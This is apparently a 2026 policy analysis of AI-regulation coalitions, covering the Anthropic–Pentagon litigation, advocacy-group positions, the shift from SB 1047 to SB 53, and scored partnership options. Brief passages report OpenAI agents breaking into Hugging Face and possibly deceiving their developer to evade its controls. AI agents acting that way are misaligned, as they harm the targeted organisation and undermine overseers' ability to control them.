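On 27 August Lin entered final judgment for Anthropic and made her injunction permanent. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticism, denied it notice and a hearing, and gone beyond the statute. According to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026), the Pentagon's only justification was a four-page memorandum that Emil Michael wrote after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. Michael assumed that Anthropic kept backdoor access to models it had delivered, a claim the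 government later dropped.

The government's conduct over Mythos also weakened its case. In FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, Lin notes that officials were discussing sensitive uses of the model with Anthropic even as they called the company a potential saboteur.

Less than a month later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. The rulings differ partly because the courts considered different statutes. The statute Lin considered covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the D.C. Circuit's covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic, whatever its motive, manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the Pentagon could reasonably worry about a defence system failing at a critical moment.

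The judges also disagreed about what had provoked the Pentagon. The majority thought it was Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) calls this inconsistent with Lin's findings. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

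The Pentagon can therefore still keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it, even though Lin struck down the broader measures. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

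### Defending the company without sharing its views

A retaliation claim protects a speaker whether or not the speaker is right. The groups could have made most of the same arguments in defense of a company that the government punished for calling AI safety a waste of time.

Their other statements confirm that they don't all share Anthropic's views. Cato had called the fear of AI a panic two years earlier. EFF complained that Anthropic itself had contributed to public anxiety about Mythos. After the August ruling, it added that the company was not "morally unimpeachable" and might permit some surveillance under certain conditions.

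*'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a Trump-aligned think tank asked the D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case, citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats from frontier AI. Here, taking those warnings seriously did not mean supporting the company.

The briefs are strong evidence of whom these groups distrust, but they give little evidence of whether a group finds catastrophic risk credible. They also don't discuss open weights.

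### What EFF has said about frontier models

EFF has more recent statements than the other groups, and they don't all take the same position. The most relevant are testimony to a House cybersecurity subcommittee on 4 June 2026 and a blog post two weeks later.

In the testimony, *Statement of Matthew Guariglia*, Guariglia (2026) says companies should be able to release new models without asking the government's permission. He calls limits on what they may release "neither appropriate nor necessary to address AI risks". In his view the government can deal with new security risks by hardening its own systems, and he makes several concrete proposals:

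- Agencies should report the software flaws they discover instead of keeping them for espionage. AI makes it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw, so a secret flaw loses value and a prompt fix gains it.
- The government should install updates faster, retire software that nobody maintains and keep accurate lists of what it runs.
- It should pay for critical software in programming languages that prevent common memory errors, which Guariglia blames for at least 65% of vulnerabilities.

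Safety advocates could support all of this, and it would help against both open and closed models. But software updates don't protect anyone from a pathogen, and Guariglia doesn't discuss that danger. He was speaking to a cybersecurity subcommittee, so the omission may reflect the subject of the hearing rather than EFF's opinion.

After the ban on foreign users, Noble and McSherry (2026) argued in the blog post *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* that AI policy should respond to real-world risk, reflect how the technology works and be "no more burdensome than necessary to protect the public". They think the export controls failed this test, because other models had similar hacking abilities but faced only a voluntary scheme that encouraged companies to submit models for testing 30 days before release.

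Noble and McSherry deny that Mythos was uniquely dangerous, and say that finding flaws in code was hardly new for a language model. They have a point about uniqueness, since the UK AI Security Institute had recorded a similar jump in cyber capability from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But they play down how large those jumps were. Guariglia had told Congress two weeks earlier that recent advances had "dramatically reduced the skill required to find vulnerabilities". If two models are equally dangerous, it is fair to ask for the same rule for both, but that rule could be strict or lenient.

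Their complaint that the government had singled out Anthropic soon became less accurate. Later in June the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners. No court has found that the export controls were retaliation. Lin's findings covered the Pentagon's designation and the accompanying orders. The controls began with a reported security problem and ended once Anthropic had agreed to work on it. Noble and McSherry treat the controls as part of the same war on the company, which is plausible but unproven.

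In the post, Noble and McSherry also criticize the administration from the opposite direction, saying it has cut back rules meant to address "even the most serious AI threats", such as AI-enabled attacks on government systems. They don't name the rules or say whether EFF wants them restored, but a group opposed to all regulation would be unlikely to make this criticism. Guariglia likewise sees a place for "carefully targeted laws that address true AI risks".

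EFF appears to accept some rules on frontier AI in principle but to reject limits on release. It might accept required tests if the developer still decided whether to release the model, or incident reports that contained no user data. It would almost certainly reject a licence requirement for publishing a model or a duty to monitor what people do with it. EFF also wants evidence of a real threat, so an independent tester's results would probably persuade it more than a company's description of its own product.

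### Comparison with the progressive groups

The table compares the six groups with the progressive organisations that signed the June 2026 letter against the Great American AI Act. A dash again marks an open question.

| Group | Main reason for distrust | Preemption of state AI laws | Mandatory disclosure by companies | Limits on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFF | State power over speech, code and privacy | – | –; asks the government to disclose more | Against (2026) |
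| ACLU | State surveillance and retaliation | – | – | – |
| FIRE | State power over speech | – | – | – |
| Cato | Both kinds | – | –; criticised a proposal for licences and audits (2024) | Against licensing (2024) |
| R Street | Mostly economic regulation | – | – | Against limits on open weights (2024) |
| TechFreedom | – | – | – | – |
| Signers of the June 2026 letter | Corporate power | Against; want a federal floor | Defended state transparency laws | Complained that the draft would keep no dangerous product off the market |

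Neither kind of distrust predicts a group's position on preemption. A free-market group may prefer one federal law to fifty state ones, or may object to giving the federal government more power. A free-speech group might support Congress overriding a state deepfake law but not a state privacy law. The progressive signers opposed preemption to keep state protections, and an opponent of regulation could join them only for a different reason.

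Mandatory disclosure could attract support from both sides, depending on the details. A disclosure law makes a company speak, so a group like FIRE may want to know whether the company must report facts, such as test results, or give an opinion on whether its model is harmful. Guariglia argues that Congress can't see the gaps in the law without more transparency from the government. An advocate could reply that companies hold much of the information Congress needs about frontier models, and ask EFF whether the same reasoning applies to the companies.

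The groups disagree most clearly over release. The progressive signers wanted a law that could keep a dangerous product off the market. EFF has rejected limits on release, and Cato objected to licensing in 2024. CDT is an exception among the progressive groups because it asked in 2024 for research before any restrictions on open models.

TechFreedom's row should stay blank until an advocate finds a filing or a position on a named bill. Free-market groups wrote a joint letter against SB 1047, but an opponent of that bill might accept one that required only disclosure.

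### Powers that officials could misuse

After the Anthropic dispute, anyone who proposes letting an agency block a model will have to explain what would stop officials from using that power against a company they dislike. Saying that the agency will be expert and well intentioned is not enough, because Lin found that Hegseth made an example of a critic by using a statute meant for genuine threats.

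A bill could reduce this danger by writing the criteria into the statute and applying them to every developer above the same threshold. It could require the agency to publish its evidence before it acts, give the company notice and a hearing, and let a court review the decision quickly. Those protections might satisfy the Foundation for American Innovation, which accepts the Pentagon's power but wants it used as Congress prescribed. They probably wouldn't persuade EFF, and they wouldn't reduce the costs that Cato and R Street object to.

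Safety advocates have their own reason to care about the case because, under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the refusals a developer trains into its model can count as manipulation of the product and so help the Pentagon justify calling the developer a supply-chain risk. If the full court agrees to rehear the case, a safety organisation could argue against that reading alongside EFF and Cato without agreeing with either about Mythos.

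## Which concessions changed positions between SB 1047 and SB 53

Most opponents of a bill say they object to its drafting, and a legislator can test which of them are sincere by changing the draft. Scott Wiener, a Democrat in the California Senate, did roughly that with SB 1047 and SB 53. The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 addressed much the same dangers with far lighter duties, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls it the first state law designed for potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

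Organisations that opposed SB 1047 because of particular clauses should have eased their opposition once Wiener removed those clauses, while those that disliked the bill's aim should have opposed SB 53 too. Comparing their positions on the two bills is a rough test, because Wiener changed many things at once, but it is better evidence of the opponents' motives than their own account.

### What the two bills required

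The table's left column follows the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version that reached Newsom. The right column follows the Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), except for the penalty, which comes from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)*.

| | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
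| Who had to comply | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Publish it, and take reasonable care to prevent mass harm | Publish it and follow it |
| Release | Forbidden if the model posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm | Allowed, with a published report on the model |
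| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down the copies it controls | No duty |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| People who modify a model | Become developers themselves if they spend over $10 million and enough computing power on fine-tuning | Become developers only if their own training uses more than 10²⁶ operations |
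| Large cloud providers | Record the identity of customers who could train a covered model | No duty |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation, for large developers |

For a model that cost $100 million to train, SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, but only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The Attorney General could also have sued for damages.

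SB 1047 neither banned nor exempted open weights. It was difficult for open developers because it also regulated "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies of a model and many modified ones. The original developer had to take reasonable care that these, as well as the original model, wouldn't cause or materially enable mass harm. Because users can strip the safeguards from published weights, the developer of a sufficiently dangerous model might have had no lawful way to publish it. Read literally, the awkwardly worded definition leaves out copies that somebody fine-tuned for less than $10 million, which the drafters probably didn't intend. SB 53 has no such duty. A large developer must assess catastrophic risk, publish a summary and follow its own plan, but the state can't forbid the release.

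SB 1047's shutdown duty covered only copies of a model under the developer's control. It could be mistaken for a ban on open weights because nobody can shut down a model that strangers have downloaded. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* urged Newsom to judge the bill by its text, and some of the opposition may have been based on a misreading of it.

Both SB 1047 and SB 53 exclude harm from information that people could already get elsewhere, but other models of the kind the bills regulate don't count as sources. A developer therefore couldn't excuse dangerous instructions by pointing out that an earlier open model gave the same ones. This deals with part of the rising-baseline problem for marginal risk that OpenAI's researchers raised about gpt-oss.

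### The open-source letter, objection by objection

Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face wrote to Wiener on 8 August 2024. They supported the goals of SB 1047 and praised CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers and startups, but asked for extensive changes.

Critics first complained that the bill was vague. It required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe, a standard it defined mainly as something short of certainty. A week later, Wiener replaced the phrase with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law, and listed what a court should consider. Calvin describes this and the other changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. At the time, Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, a sponsor of the bill, but Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key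 Amendments* (2024) reports the same main amendments.

Their most substantial objection was that developers would have to vouch for what other people did. The developer of a word processor, they wrote, can't promise that nobody will use it to draft a ransom note, and making developers control their users would damage privacy. The comparison is weak, because a ransom note doesn't cause mass casualties and a criminal can write one without help. The underlying complaint is stronger, because SB 1047 expected developers to test for risks from modified versions, and no one can test every version that strangers might make.

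The letter had asked legislators to divide responsibility according to what each party could control, and Wiener's amendments partly did so. A developer would be responsible only for harm that its model had caused or materially enabled. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have no duties, and no agency could lower that figure. This protected hobbyists and small companies, but it also left the original developer solely responsible for what those groups made.

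The signatories also distrusted the Frontier Model Division, a new agency that could change the computing threshold starting in 2027. They feared that startups and universities would soon exceed the threshold. That fear seems exaggerated. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*, written before the amendments, shows that a newly trained model would still have had to cost over $100 million to be covered. Wiener dropped the division but gave its power over thresholds to an existing agency, under a nine-member board with one seat for the open-source community.

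Finally, they wanted a broader definition of open-source AI that would include models released with legal or technical restrictions, and suggested that the Open Source Initiative help write it. The Initiative was an odd choice, because the definition it published later that year rejects restrictions on use. The bill that passed doesn't define open-source AI in its main list of definitions, so the legislature dropped the term instead of broadening it.

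| Objection | August 2024 amendments | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| "Reasonable assurance" is too vague | Met: "reasonable care", with factors for courts | Met: no such standard |
| Developers must vouch for what others do with a model | Partly met: only for harm the model materially enabled | Mostly met: no duty to prevent misuse of copies, though incident reporting is unclear |
| An agency can change who is covered | Partly met: a different agency, with a board above it | Met: only the legislature can |
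| The definition of open source is too narrow | Not met: dropped by the time the bill passed | Not met: no definition |
| Responsibility should be shared along the chain | Not met: small modifiers exempt, original developer still responsible | Not met: the duty disappears for everyone |

SB 53's approach to thresholds is very close to what the letter requested. The California Department of Technology recommends changes each year after consulting academics, companies, government bodies and the open-source community. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General make the changes directly.

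### What the three signatories did next

After SB 1047 passed, Mozilla asked Newsom in a statement to consider the harm the bill might do to open source and to pursue alternatives that "address concrete AI risks". It thanked Wiener for many positive changes but still singled out one clause, the board's oversight of computing thresholds, saying the bill didn't require the thresholds to be updated as AI proved safe. This was only partly right. The bill required yearly updates so that the thresholds would apply to models posing significant risk, but it didn't require raising them if models proved harmless.

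The amendments therefore shortened Mozilla's list of complaints without changing its position. Mozilla may have still objected because of the remaining clause, or it might have found another objection if that clause had been removed. The request in the August letter for changes to the bill's "fundamental structure" gives some support to the second explanation.

Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face do not appear on the Assembly committee's list of supporters and opponents of SB 53, or on the list in the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025). SB 53 also removed the board, so their positions on it should have settled the question, but their absence from both lists has at least three possible explanations.

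The organisations that filed nothing on SB 53 may have been content with it. The bill met most of what they had asked for, and organisations often don't file when they have nothing left to oppose.

EleutherAI may not have cared about SB 53. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, each of its filtered models took about 2.3 × 10²² operations to train, less than 1/4,000 of the bill's threshold. But EleutherAI objected to SB 1047, which used the same threshold. It probably objected because small groups build on weights that large companies publish, and SB 1047 gave those companies a reason to stop publishing them. SB 53 mostly doesn't, so it is hard to tell whether EleutherAI was indifferent to the bill or content with it.

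The groups may have run out of time. Wiener's last major amendments are dated 5 September 2025, and both chambers had voted by the 13th. The Assembly committee warned that some groups might not have updated their positions. The short window explains why a group might not have revised its position. It explains less well why a group had no position on file, since the bill had been through its first Senate committee in March.

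The official lists are also unreliable. The Senate's list, verified on 9 September, omits both Anthropic as a supporter and the Chamber of Progress as an opponent. The Assembly's list, two days later, includes both but omits the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which the Senate lists as a supporter. Neither list would record a blog post or a call to Wiener's office. At most, the lists show that the three signatories registered no position, which does not mean they supported the bill.

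### The business groups

On 28 August 2024, after the amendments, eight organisations asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. Chamber of Progress signed with the Bay Area Council, Context Fund, Engine, NetChoice, the R Street Institute, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and TechFreedom, according to its *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024). In their letter, they quoted the bill's concern with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and replied that "These harms are theoretical", while the damage to California's economy was "all too real". By opposing the bill on these grounds, R Street and TechFreedom made plain that they gave catastrophic risk little weight in 2024.

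Two of the eight, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, then opposed SB 53. Wiener had by then dropped the release ban, the audits and the duty of care, and had cut SB 53's own maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The bill mostly required disclosure and incident reports and protected whistleblowers, so the two groups must object to its aim or to California regulating AI developers at all. The other six registered no position. Some are national organisations that may not comment on every state bill, so their silence is even weaker evidence of their views than Mozilla's.

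The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said they would oppose SB 53 unless Wiener amended it. In a joint letter, which the Assembly committee reproduces, they thanked him for improvements and asked for more, including 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty. They mainly objected to the bill's focus on large developers, pointing to DeepSeek as proof that a small company can build a powerful and possibly risky model.

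Wiener raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to spare smaller open-weight developers, which strengthened the trade groups' objection to the threshold. Open-source groups have reason to be cautious about joining that objection, because if Wiener had agreed to it, those developers would have taken on the full set of duties.

The trade groups made one request that open-source groups could share, which was for the law to state that a developer's duties end once unaffiliated people have substantially modified its model. SB 53 requires a developer to report critical incidents "pertaining to" its frontier models, but doesn't specify whether that includes an altered copy on somebody else's computer. The developer only has to report incidents it discovers, so it doesn't have to monitor users.

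Newsom's change of position is the hardest to explain from his stated reasons. In his veto message, he complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53 is worse on that point, because it has the same computing threshold and adds a revenue test for most duties, but he signed it. He probably cared more that SB 53 imposed lighter duties and drew on a report he had commissioned after the veto, though that report had also cautioned against thresholds based on the developer's size.

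### The supporters SB 53 attracted

Anthropic's support for SB 53 is the clearest case of a company responding to the change in regulatory method. Its letter to the legislature contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous bill. SB 53 required little change from Anthropic, which already published a safety policy and reports on its models, and the law would stop competitors from doing less.

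Several rights groups also supported it. StateScoop's *Advocacy groups urge Newsom to sign California’s AI bill* reports on a letter from a coalition that included the Center for AI and Digital Policy, the Center for Digital Democracy and Tech Oversight California. The passages it quotes are about the failure to regulate social media and young people's exposure to advanced AI, not weapons. These groups backed a law on catastrophic risk for their own reasons.

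Oakland Privacy also supported SB 53. SB 1047 would have made operators of large computing clusters collect customers' payment details, keep the internet addresses they used and hand records to the Attorney General on request. SB 53 has none of these requirements. Removing them may have made the bill easier for a privacy group to endorse, although the lists don't show that this was the reason. Mozilla's letter expressed concern about users' privacy but didn't mention these requirements.

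Legislative votes are a poor measure of how much consensus the concessions produced. The Senate passed an early version of SB 53 by 37 to 0 in May 2025 and the final version by 29 to 8 in September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The Assembly had rewritten the bill in between, so the senators who voted in May were voting on a different text from the one Newsom signed.

### Salib's puzzle

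Some opponents of these bills accept that AI could cause a catastrophe. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, asks why such people keep opposing the laws written to prevent one. He has in mind Kevin Frazier, who opposed New York's RAISE Act, and Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein, who criticised SB 1047 and wanted Congress to override state AI laws. Salib is sceptical of most AI regulation himself. His argument goes like this:

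1. Their objections are fair but would apply to almost any law. Every statute has some vague terms, every enforcer has a limited budget, and every fine hurts a small company more than a large one.
2. SB 1047 and RAISE did well by these standards. They covered only companies that spent over $100 million on training, let those companies choose their own safeguards and allowed no private lawsuits.
3. A first state law can't create a patchwork of conflicting ones. If a patchwork developed later, Congress could still override it.
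4. Congress was unlikely to pass a safety law soon, and the average AI bill is much worse than these two. Rejecting them would therefore lead to a worse law or none.

The puzzle doesn't apply to opponents who doubted the danger, because their position involved no contradiction. The business coalition called the harms theoretical, and so did Mozilla in its introduction to the August letter ("as of now theoretical").

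For those who do accept it, the best reply is that waiting worked, because three months after Salib published his article, California had a law that addressed many of the critics' complaints. Frazier had said that RAISE's penalties might be both too small and too large, that its terms were ambiguous, that New York's Attorney General lacked resources, and that there weren't enough auditors. SB 53 requires no auditors, sets no standard of "unreasonable" risk, and caps penalties at a sum that large developers can easily afford. Only the worry about state resources clearly remains. Salib could answer that SB 53 protects people less than SB 1047 would have, and that California went without any such law for a year. Whether the wait was worthwhile depends on how much SB 1047's duty of care and release ban would have achieved.

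Another reply is that a law aimed at a real danger can still make matters worse. If SB 1047 had led large companies to stop publishing weights, researchers and defenders would have lost useful models. Salib's point about general objections doesn't address this specific one. The $100 million threshold doesn't address it either, because small developers who are protected from the law could still lose the weights they build on.

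Critics could also argue that a first law deserves more scrutiny because other states will copy it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, credits SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Salib expected states to copy one another and thought this would help avoid conflicting rules, but copying also spreads any mistakes. He was right about Congress, though, which still hadn't passed a frontier AI law when the report came out in November 2026.

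A fair test of these critics is whether they supported SB 53 after it addressed their complaints. Ball later joined the advisory group for the Carnegie report on making SB 53 work, which shows he was willing to help with the law but not that he would have voted for it.

### The later state bills and SB 53's first year

Commentators' reactions to New York's RAISE Act support Salib's pattern. The version the legislature passed in 2025 was stricter than SB 53, with incident reports due within 72 hours and penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences. According to Salib, Frazier's objections to it were mostly the same as those Ball and Rozenshtein had raised against SB 1047.

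Illinois' SB 315 requires outside audits, which Wiener gave up in September 2025, so a state can pass a frontier law without making that concession. To learn whether the audit requirement lost the Illinois sponsors any support, an advocate would have to compare the letters on successive drafts, as one can in California. California's SB 813 needs the same comparison before anyone counts it as evidence for or against the pattern.

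The evidence that SB 53 is a light burden on open developers comes mostly from its text. Publishing weights counts as deploying a model, so a covered developer must issue a report when it publishes them. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue need only report basic facts such as the release date, the languages, the intended uses and a way to contact the developer. An ordinary model card that contains these facts is enough. Developers under the computing threshold have no duties. The Carnegie report's summary focuses on what the government is learning from the law and doesn't discuss the burden on open developers. Some of the report's writers also have a stake in the law's success. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the working group whose report SB 53 drew on.

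The first year has shown more about what safety advocates lost through the concessions. To address opponents' concerns, Wiener narrowed some categories of reportable incident to cases where someone is injured or killed. Nobody died in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. SB 53 would have required a report only if OpenAI's agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Lawyers could dispute each condition. SB 1047 would have covered a model that acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of mass harm, a description that fits the intrusion better.

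The Carnegie report now says California will need to ensure that the government hears enough about serious incidents. The narrower definition may have helped win over Anthropic or Newsom, but the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group were still listed as opponents six days after the amendment.

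## Choosing partners for a proposal and avoiding failed partnerships

A safety advocate should work out how much agreement a partnership needs before making concessions like Wiener's. Researchers who run an experiment together need much less agreement than organisations that lobby together for years.

### Three kinds of partnership

Partners in joint research need to agree on a question, a method and what they will publish, but they can disagree about what laws should follow from the findings. EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute could study data filtering together without agreeing on whether a government should ever block a model release. In research on open models, the terms of publication need the most care, because one partner may want to publish a dataset that the other considers dangerous.

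A one-issue alliance needs a single demand, such as a vote against a particular clause. Partners can support it for different reasons, but they should discuss early on what would satisfy each of them. Opponents of the June 2026 preemption draft began to judge the matter separately once its sponsors offered a narrower bill.

A lasting coalition has to respond to future bills, so its members need similar views on who should hold power over AI, a quick way to decide on amendments, and rules about money and who speaks for the group. No coalition of this kind between safety and digital-rights groups is known. Demand Progress organised three large letters against preemption in about a year, but each had one target.

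### The Columbia Convening

The best example of joint research across these communities began less than two months after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. On 19 November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought more than 45 people to San Francisco to discuss how to make open models safer. Three of the bill's critics, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, took part. Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety* also lists participants from Meta, Mistral, Google DeepMind, Nvidia, the Linux Foundation, CDT and the AI Now Institute. Robert Reich came from the US AI Safety Institute, the government testing body that later became CAISI.

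A working group of twelve spent six weeks beforehand on a 40-page background paper. This probably helped, since the participants came for different reasons. After an earlier meeting in the series in February 2024, the organisers wrote in Mozilla's *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* that some people valued openness for its own sake, while others saw it as a means to competition, civil rights or workers' influence over AI.

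The participants produced a research agenda, a map of the safety tools that developers of open systems have and lack, and a plan for better content filters. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) sets out the results and describes an important gap in filtering. Companies that sell access to a closed model usually build some filters into the service, but anyone who downloads an open model has to find, test and connect their own. Developers have no standard way to compare these filters, and the tools often don't work together.

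The discussion of AI agents has held up well. Participants considered everyday cases, such as an agent that picks a babysitter or books a holiday, and noticed that an agent's steps can each look harmless but together cause damage. Filters that check one piece of text at a time may miss this. Twenty months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which showed how serious the problem could be.

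The agenda is less useful on catastrophic misuse. François and colleagues mention bioterrorism as an example of deliberate harm, but their five priorities are public participation, content filters, shared infrastructure, safeguards for agents and broader lists of harms. Very few of the listed participants came from organisations focused mainly on reducing catastrophic risk, which may explain the choice of priorities. Several participants wanted more attention to military uses of AI and to the people it already harms.

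François and colleagues also argue that openness can improve safety. They quote the US cybersecurity agency's view that open security tools have helped defenders more than attackers. A safety advocate may think the comparison doesn't hold for biology and still use the map of missing tools. The group did not have to settle that dispute to do its work, and it made no joint demand for legislation.

The organisers say that the agenda informed parts of France's AI Action Summit in February 2025, but it is hard to tell what the summit would have done without them.

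### ROOST's shared tools

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit that builds and maintains open-source safety software, launched at the same summit. Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* reported $27 million in funding from Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and others, while ROOST (2026) gives $28 million. Camille François, the first-named contributor to the Columbia proceedings, also wrote ROOST's review of its first year, and Juliet Shen listed both Columbia and ROOST as affiliations.

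In that review, François (2025), in *ROOST in Review*, lists several working products:

- Osprey, which Discord donated, helps a platform's staff detect harmful content and investigate incidents.
- Coop gives human moderators a system for reviewing content and reporting child sexual abuse material to the American clearing house for such reports. ROOST acquired it from a company called Cove.
- gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model that ROOST released with OpenAI, judges content against whatever policy the user supplies.

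ROOST has continued to deliver since then. In June 2026, it announced *Coop 1.0* and a partnership with Mila, a Canadian AI institute, on open guardrails for young people's safety. François admitted at the end of 2025 that some of the most urgently needed open tools, particularly for child safety, were still unavailable.

ROOST is closer to a lasting coalition than the convening was, with its own money and a committee that makes technical decisions. But its partners have agreed to maintain software, which is much easier than agreeing on a law. The tools also protect people only where somebody chooses to run them. A platform can use gpt-oss-safeguard to check what its users post, but a person running a model alone can leave it out. For an advocate worried about pathogens, ROOST is mainly useful for getting to know engineers who might later help with harder problems.

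OpenAI supported ROOST, but it was not an easy partner on legislation. In the same year, it demanded documents from several non-profits that had criticised it.

### One-issue campaigns

Alliances on legislation have had mixed results. The campaign against the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws succeeded, and later that year both safety and rights groups supported SB 53. Encode worked on the bill, while CAIDP and other rights groups urged Newsom to sign it. StateScoop describes the rights groups' approach as "trust but verify", under which developers would publish safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers from retaliation. The safety and rights groups supported the bill in parallel more than they campaigned together, though the difference may not matter much to a governor deciding whether to sign.

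The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring was a more deliberate alliance. Encode and The Midas Project, a small AI watchdog, backed an open letter to OpenAI about its plan to become a for-profit business. Tyler Johnston, The Midas Project's founder, says the campaign organised the letter with many of the civil-society groups OpenAI had consulted about the plan. Eko, which campaigns against corporate misconduct, ran its own petition. These efforts didn't stop OpenAI, which completed its conversion into a for-profit public benefit corporation in October 2025, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands*.

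### Scoring factions against proposals

The table below scores recorded support as +1, silence as 0 and recorded opposition as −1. Each row uses the record of the people or groups named in it. The table is illustrative, and choosing different organisations would change some of the scores.

An organization gets a score other than 0 only if it has taken a position on the measure itself, or on a bill that does little else. Voluntary work doesn't count as support for a legal duty, so Hugging Face gets a 0 for incident reporting even though it helped draft industry guidelines on the subject.

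| Faction | Safety research on open models | Published safety plans | Whistleblower protection | Outside audits | Incident reporting | Limits on releasing weights | Agreed slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight researchers (EleutherAI, Hugging Face) | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Openness advocates who accept catastrophic risk (Harris, Özcan and colleagues) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
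| Openness advocates who doubt it (Lambert, AI Frontiers) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Free-software groups (Free Software Foundation, Software Freedom Conservancy) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Progressive rights groups (CAIDP, Center for Digital Democracy, Tech Oversight California) | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Civil-liberties groups (EFF) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Free-market groups (Cato, R Street, TechFreedom) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
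| Business groups (Chamber of Progress, Silicon Valley Leadership Group) | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Most of the table is zeros, so it mainly shows how many organisations an advocate still needs to ask. Several entries also depend on judgement. AI Frontiers would accept a duty to get outside evaluations if one proved necessary, which is more favourable than saying nothing but too conditional for a +1. CAIDP's president signed the 2023 pause letter, but that is not evidence that CAIDP would back an agreed slowdown today. The −1 for open-weight researchers is based on Hugging Face's opposition to "premature" restrictions, so they might be less opposed to a limit that followed a damning test result.

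### Two proposals, with numbers

Suppose an advocate drafts a disclosure bill that combines published safety plans, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. The advocate then considers adding a power to block the release of dangerous model weights, or proposing that power alone.

| Proposal | Support | Opposition | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure bill | Progressive rights groups, +3 | Business groups, −3 | 0 |
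| Disclosure bill with a release limit | Progressive rights groups, +3; openness advocates who accept the risk, +1 | Business groups, −4; open-weight researchers, doubters, civil-liberties and free-market groups, −1 each | −4 |
| Release limit alone | Openness advocates who accept the risk, +1 | Open-weight researchers, doubters, civil-liberties, free-market and business groups, −1 each | −4 |
| Release limit with money for safety research on open models | Openness advocates who accept the risk, +1 | Doubters, civil-liberties, free-market and business groups, −1 each | −3 |

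Adding the release limit to the disclosure bill wins the support of Harris and Özcan's camp but turns four silent factions into opponents. An advocate would then lose the chance to get EFF or Hugging Face to back the disclosure rules.

The advocate could also try to win over the open-weight researchers by replacing the power to block a release with a duty to test the model and publish the results. Some of the doubters might join too. But Harris and Özcan's camp supported the proposal because release would depend on the evidence, and the new version leaves the decision to the developer. They might accept it as a first step or decide it isn't worth their effort.

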